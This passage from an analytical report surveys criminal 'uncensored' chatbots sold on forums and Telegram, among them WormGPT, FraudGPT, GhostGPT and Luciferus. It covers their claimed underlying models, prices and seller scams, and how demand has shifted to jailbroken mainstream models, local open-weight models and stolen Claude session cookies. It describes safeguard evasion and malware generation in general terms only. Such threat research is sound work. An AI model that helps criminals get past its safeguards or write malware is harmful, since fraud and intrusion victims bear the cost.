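The security news site Krebs on Security (2023) traced "Last" to a 23-year-old programmer in Portugal and interviewed him. He said roughly 200 customers had paid. Lin and colleagues traced only 84 payments, though customers may have paid in ways they could not see. Last also said that WormGPT now blocked some subjects, including ransomware and financial crime, and that he was working on blocking BEC. He wanted people to see it as uncensored but not criminal. Yet in late July he was still telling a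 forum member that WormGPT's malware would get past most antivirus programs.

The interview appeared on 8 August 2023. That day the creator stopped selling WormGPT, about two months after its release, and blamed the media attention.

Accounts differ on whether WormGPT was a custom model. Its creator told customers that it was fully customised and did not depend on a ChatGPT jailbreak. Sancho and Ciancaglini thought it was probably the only "actual custom LLM" mentioned on Hack Forums. But the creator told Krebs that the service had used GPT-J 6B since its launch, a six-billion-parameter open-weight model that the research group EleutherAI released in 2021.

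Both descriptions can be right if "custom" means that the creator trained GPT-J further on his own data. "Adapted" would be clearer, since he did not build the model from scratch. The evidence for the further training is mainly his own account. Lin and colleagues classify WormGPT as further trained, but they never received the copy they paid for. The creator kept his training data secret, and he admitted to Krebs that WormGPT was no different from "any other uncensored AI" except that its dataset was large.

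Other sellers soon began using the name. In their review of 2025, Ciancaglini and Sancho found several Telegram channels and chatbots using it, and thought it very unlikely that any were connected to the original. The operators of one website using a shortened form of the name claimed to have raised more than $3 million from 147 investors for a new model, but the researchers could not confirm the figure.

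Abnormal also lists WolfGPT and EscapeGPT as variants of WormGPT, though neither seems to have shared its technology. WolfGPT's seller advertised it on Telegram in July 2023 as better than both WormGPT and ChatGPT, but its code sent requests to an old OpenAI model. According to TrendAI's *Back to the Hype* (2024), EscapeGPT's seller openly offered a jailbreak for an existing model.

### FraudGPT and cheated buyers

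FraudGPT circulated on Telegram from 22 July 2023, according to the security company Netenrich. The seller promised help with phishing emails, hacking tools and payment card fraud. He also claimed to be a verified vendor on several dark-web marketplaces. Netenrich guessed that he had moved to Telegram because marketplace operators often shut down and keep their users' money.

Cisco Talos contacted FraudGPT's seller, who used the name CanadianKingpin12, and after long negotiations received a username and password for the service's website, but they did not work. The seller then asked for cryptocurrency to pay for a "crack" that would get past the login page. Talos concluded that he had no product, and several other people also reported losing money to him. Lin and colleagues had also paid for FraudGPT and received nothing.

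Sancho and Ciancaglini found only advertisements and demonstration videos when they looked for FraudGPT in 2023. A Telegram channel called Cashflow Cartel offered it with three other chatbots, DarkBARD, DarkBERT and DarkGPT. The researchers doubted that anyone had developed four models at once, since even WormGPT had taken a team months. They suspected the chatbots were wrappers around ChatGPT or Google's Bard, running on stolen accounts. By August the channel had removed all four offers.

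Rapid7's 2026 survey, by contrast, describes FraudGPT as a lasting "staple of the underground economy" that fraudsters use to design phishing pages and write scam scripts. The survey shows FraudGPT's website but reports no purchase or test. Talos also found a website but could not log in. The two failed purchases are better evidence about the original FraudGPT than a screenshot of its home page, though someone may now be selling a working chatbot under that name, as others have done with WormGPT.

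### Prices and features

Sellers of the newest services make larger claims than GhostGPT's seller did. Trellix's *Weaponized AI* (2026) describes MessiahGPT, whose operator claims to have trained a model from scratch without any safeguards. The security company could not verify this claim, which is hard to believe given the cost of training a large model and the advertised starting price of $8 a month. Ticong (2026), in *‘MessiahGPT’ AI Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware*, notes that the public website now mentions coding and penetration testing, while the forum advertisement had openly offered ransomware.

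Luciferus appeared on the cybercrime forum Exploit on 24 August 2026. Its seller claims it runs on a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters. The security company Sophos suspects, with low confidence, that it runs on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen (Markovic, 2026, *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude*). Sophos asked the cheapest version for a simple program to control someone else's computer remotely. It returned source code with an explanation in Russian, but the researchers did not run the code.

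The table sets these services beside GhostGPT and the others for which researchers have published prices and some information about the model.

| Service | First sold or reported | Price | Means of delivery | Known or claimed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WormGPT | June 2023 | €100 a month or €550 a year | Hack Forums, Telegram sales channel | GPT-J with further training, according to its creator |
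| FraudGPT | July 2023 | $200 a month to $1,700 a year | Telegram, dark-web site | Unknown; some buyers received nothing |
| GhostGPT | November 2024 | $50 a week, $150 a month or $300 for three months | Telegram bot | Unknown; probably a wrapper |
| KawaiiGPT | July 2025 | Free | GitHub, a site for sharing code | DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi-K2, through a wrapper |
| WormGPT 4 | September 2025 | $50 a month, $175 a year or $220 for lifetime access | Website, Telegram | Not disclosed |
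| Kriminal.ai | August 2026 | Free tier; $12.99 to $99 a month | Website | Mainly Grok |
| MessiahGPT | August 2026 | 50 free queries; from $8 a month | Website, with a Telegram community | Operator claims a model trained from scratch |
| Luciferus | August 2026 | $35 to $75 a month on the forum; $22 to $47.14 on its website | Forum, website | Seller claims its own model; Sophos suspects Qwen |

Sources disagree about several of these prices. For WormGPT, the table uses the figures that Sancho and Ciancaglini took from the seller's posts, where the seller also offered a private installation for €5,000. Simonovich gives a monthly range of €60 to €100. Krebs reports licences at €500 to €5,000, a range that probably leaves out the monthly plan. The FraudGPT prices come from Netenrich, but Cashflow Cartel, which claimed to be a reseller, asked only $90 a month.

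The WormGPT 4 prices come from a sales page that Unit 42 reproduced. ReliaQuest, another security company, found a chatbot called WormGPT at $15 or $50 a month, though this could be a different seller using the name. Luciferus has two sets of prices because its forum advertisement and website list different ones, and Sophos could not explain why.

A month of GhostGPT cost $150, more than a month of WormGPT. Jackson had contrasted GhostGPT with chatbots costing hundreds or thousands of dollars a month, but its price was near the top of the range for the services that Lin and colleagues studied in 2023, which cost between $5 and $199. Unit 42 later found WormGPT 4 at a third of GhostGPT's monthly price.

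The cheapest plans have become cheaper since then, but the comparison is rough because the plans allow different amounts of use. Kriminal's $12.99 plan includes about 200 messages a month, according to ThreatDown, while nobody has reported whether GhostGPT had a limit. Not every seller cut prices; Xanthorox cost $300 a month in 2025.

Little about GhostGPT was new. WormGPT's seller had already promised fast replies, privacy and no censorship. Hughes and colleagues reproduce an advertisement for an unnamed chatbot, which is almost certainly his because it opens with the same words as the WormGPT advertisement that Krebs quotes. WormGPT's creator also sold licences through a Telegram channel. By October 2024, another seller was offering a WormGPT bot that customers used inside Telegram, as they would use GhostGPT a few weeks later. That seller's channel had about 7,500 members when Simonovich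 examined it.

GhostGPT is the only service in the table with a one-week plan, which let buyers try the bot for $50. That would have been useful when other sellers were taking money and delivering nothing.

### Where demand has gone

Criminals now have alternatives to a branded chatbot, including mainstream models, open-weight models on their own machines, and stolen or resold accounts. All three appear repeatedly in security companies' reports from 2026.

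The move to mainstream models began before GhostGPT. Hughes and colleagues found that forum discussion of criminal chatbots had largely given way to discussion of jailbreaking ordinary ones. Many reviewers said the criminal products were not particularly useful, and the researchers found no significant evidence of users reporting success with them. Mainstream models are generally more capable, and users who can get past their safeguards don't need a criminal service to do it for them.

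In 2025 Anthropic disclosed one serious case of such misuse, in which a group with suspected links to China had used Claude in a spying campaign against government bodies. According to Ciancaglini and Sancho's summary of the company's report, the group used Claude to research targets, prepare spear-phishing emails and develop malicious scripts. CyberScoop's *Underground AI models promise to be hackers ‘cyber pentesting waifu’* says that the campaign automated large parts of successful attacks and went beyond what Unit 42 had seen from WormGPT 4 and KawaiiGPT. The case shows what experts can do with a mainstream model, but the spies probably had far more money and skill than an ordinary fraudster, so it is weak evidence of what a typical GhostGPT customer could have done with one.

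Jailbreaks have become less attractive as AI companies improve their safeguards. One forum user quoted by ReliaQuest complained that GPT models had been "unusable for a long time". ReliaQuest sees a more lasting shift towards uncensored open-weight models, such as versions of Qwen and Mistral, whose users accept weaker output in return for reliability and control. It concludes that imperfect safeguards are still useful if they push criminals towards weaker models.

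Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which covers January to June, also describes criminals running more AI tools on their own machines and relying less on forums to find or build them. This is difficult to measure because a criminal who runs a model privately may leave no forum posts about it. However, earlier evidence indicates that knowledge of how to do this was spreading. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) examined listings from three underground forums and found skilled users explaining how to build local chatbots from uncensored models instead of paying for a criminal service. One had shared a script for a local chatbot called DarkGPT.

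SiliconANGLE reports that the openly "uncensored" models ThreatDown counted on Hugging Face were downloaded more than 22 million times in 30 days. The figure doesn't show how many of the people downloading them were criminals.

Stolen accounts give criminals access to a good model at someone else's expense. Trellix found a trader on Exploit using a bot to buy Claude session cookies, the small pieces of data that keep a user logged in to a website. The trader paid between $0.50 and $35 for each one, depending on the type of subscription and its remaining allowance. Anyone who uses such a cookie appears in Anthropic's records as the real customer. Rapid7 adds that a stolen business account may also contain confidential files and past conversations, which a thief can use for fraud or extortion.

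An ordinary stolen account still has the model's usual safeguards, so its new user needs a jailbreak for openly criminal requests. This may explain the interest in accounts from programmes that place fewer restrictions on approved security professionals. ReliaQuest saw a seller offer such accounts at $140 and then raise the price to as much as $600, citing high demand. It could not confirm that the accounts were real.

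There is still demand for services like GhostGPT. Flashpoint finds that sellers of criminal AI services continue to favour messaging apps such as Telegram. Trellix describes a current Telegram bot named DarkGPT that gives new users three free queries before they have to pay. It is unclear whether this bot is connected to the earlier products of that name, or which model it uses.

### Growing trade or recycled brands

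Several security companies describe branded criminal chatbots as a growing business. Trellix calls the services it found in 2026 "commercial, maintained, and in active use". Unit 42 treats WormGPT 4's subscription plans as a sign that the trade has matured. Sophos describes Luciferus as part of a wider trend of criminals selling AI services.

Rapid7 is more doubtful about the brands, despite its confidence in FraudGPT. It describes many of the smaller ones as short-lived rebrandings or "scam-of-the-month" services, and thinks the name on a chatbot matters less than the model and the operator behind it. Cisco Talos argues that fraud by sellers is one reason many criminals turn to legitimate models instead. Ciancaglini and Sancho think the market is thriving but has settled around a few lasting services that mostly resell jailbroken access to commercial models.

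These views conflict less than they seem to, because a seller can set up a new wrapper quickly, and so the number of brands can grow without a similar increase in customers or capabilities. Flashpoint counted more than 22 million posts in six months that discussed or advertised AI for crime, but it also describes heavy spamming by sellers, which makes the count a poor measure of demand.

The few available usage figures are small. Kriminal's website claimed more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages. That is about eight messages per user, which looks more like people trying out a chatbot than relying on it. KawaiiGPT's creator claimed over 500 registered users, even though the tool was free. Both sources had an interest in making their products look popular.

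All the companies quoted here sell security products or services and stand to gain from a growing threat. Trellix recommends its own AI product at the end of its report, and Flashpoint tells readers they need the kind of underground monitoring it sells. Their broad claims about growth call for the same caution as Abnormal's. ReliaQuest has the same incentive but plays down the importance of branded chatbots. A director at Unit 42 told CyberScoop that most of the malware that language models wrote in the company's internal tests was easy to detect.

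Hughes and colleagues provide a useful check because they are academic researchers with no security product to sell. Their forum data ends in December 2025, so it cannot rule out growth in 2026. But the earlier brands apparently found few satisfied customers, which gives some reason to doubt that the newest ones have found many.
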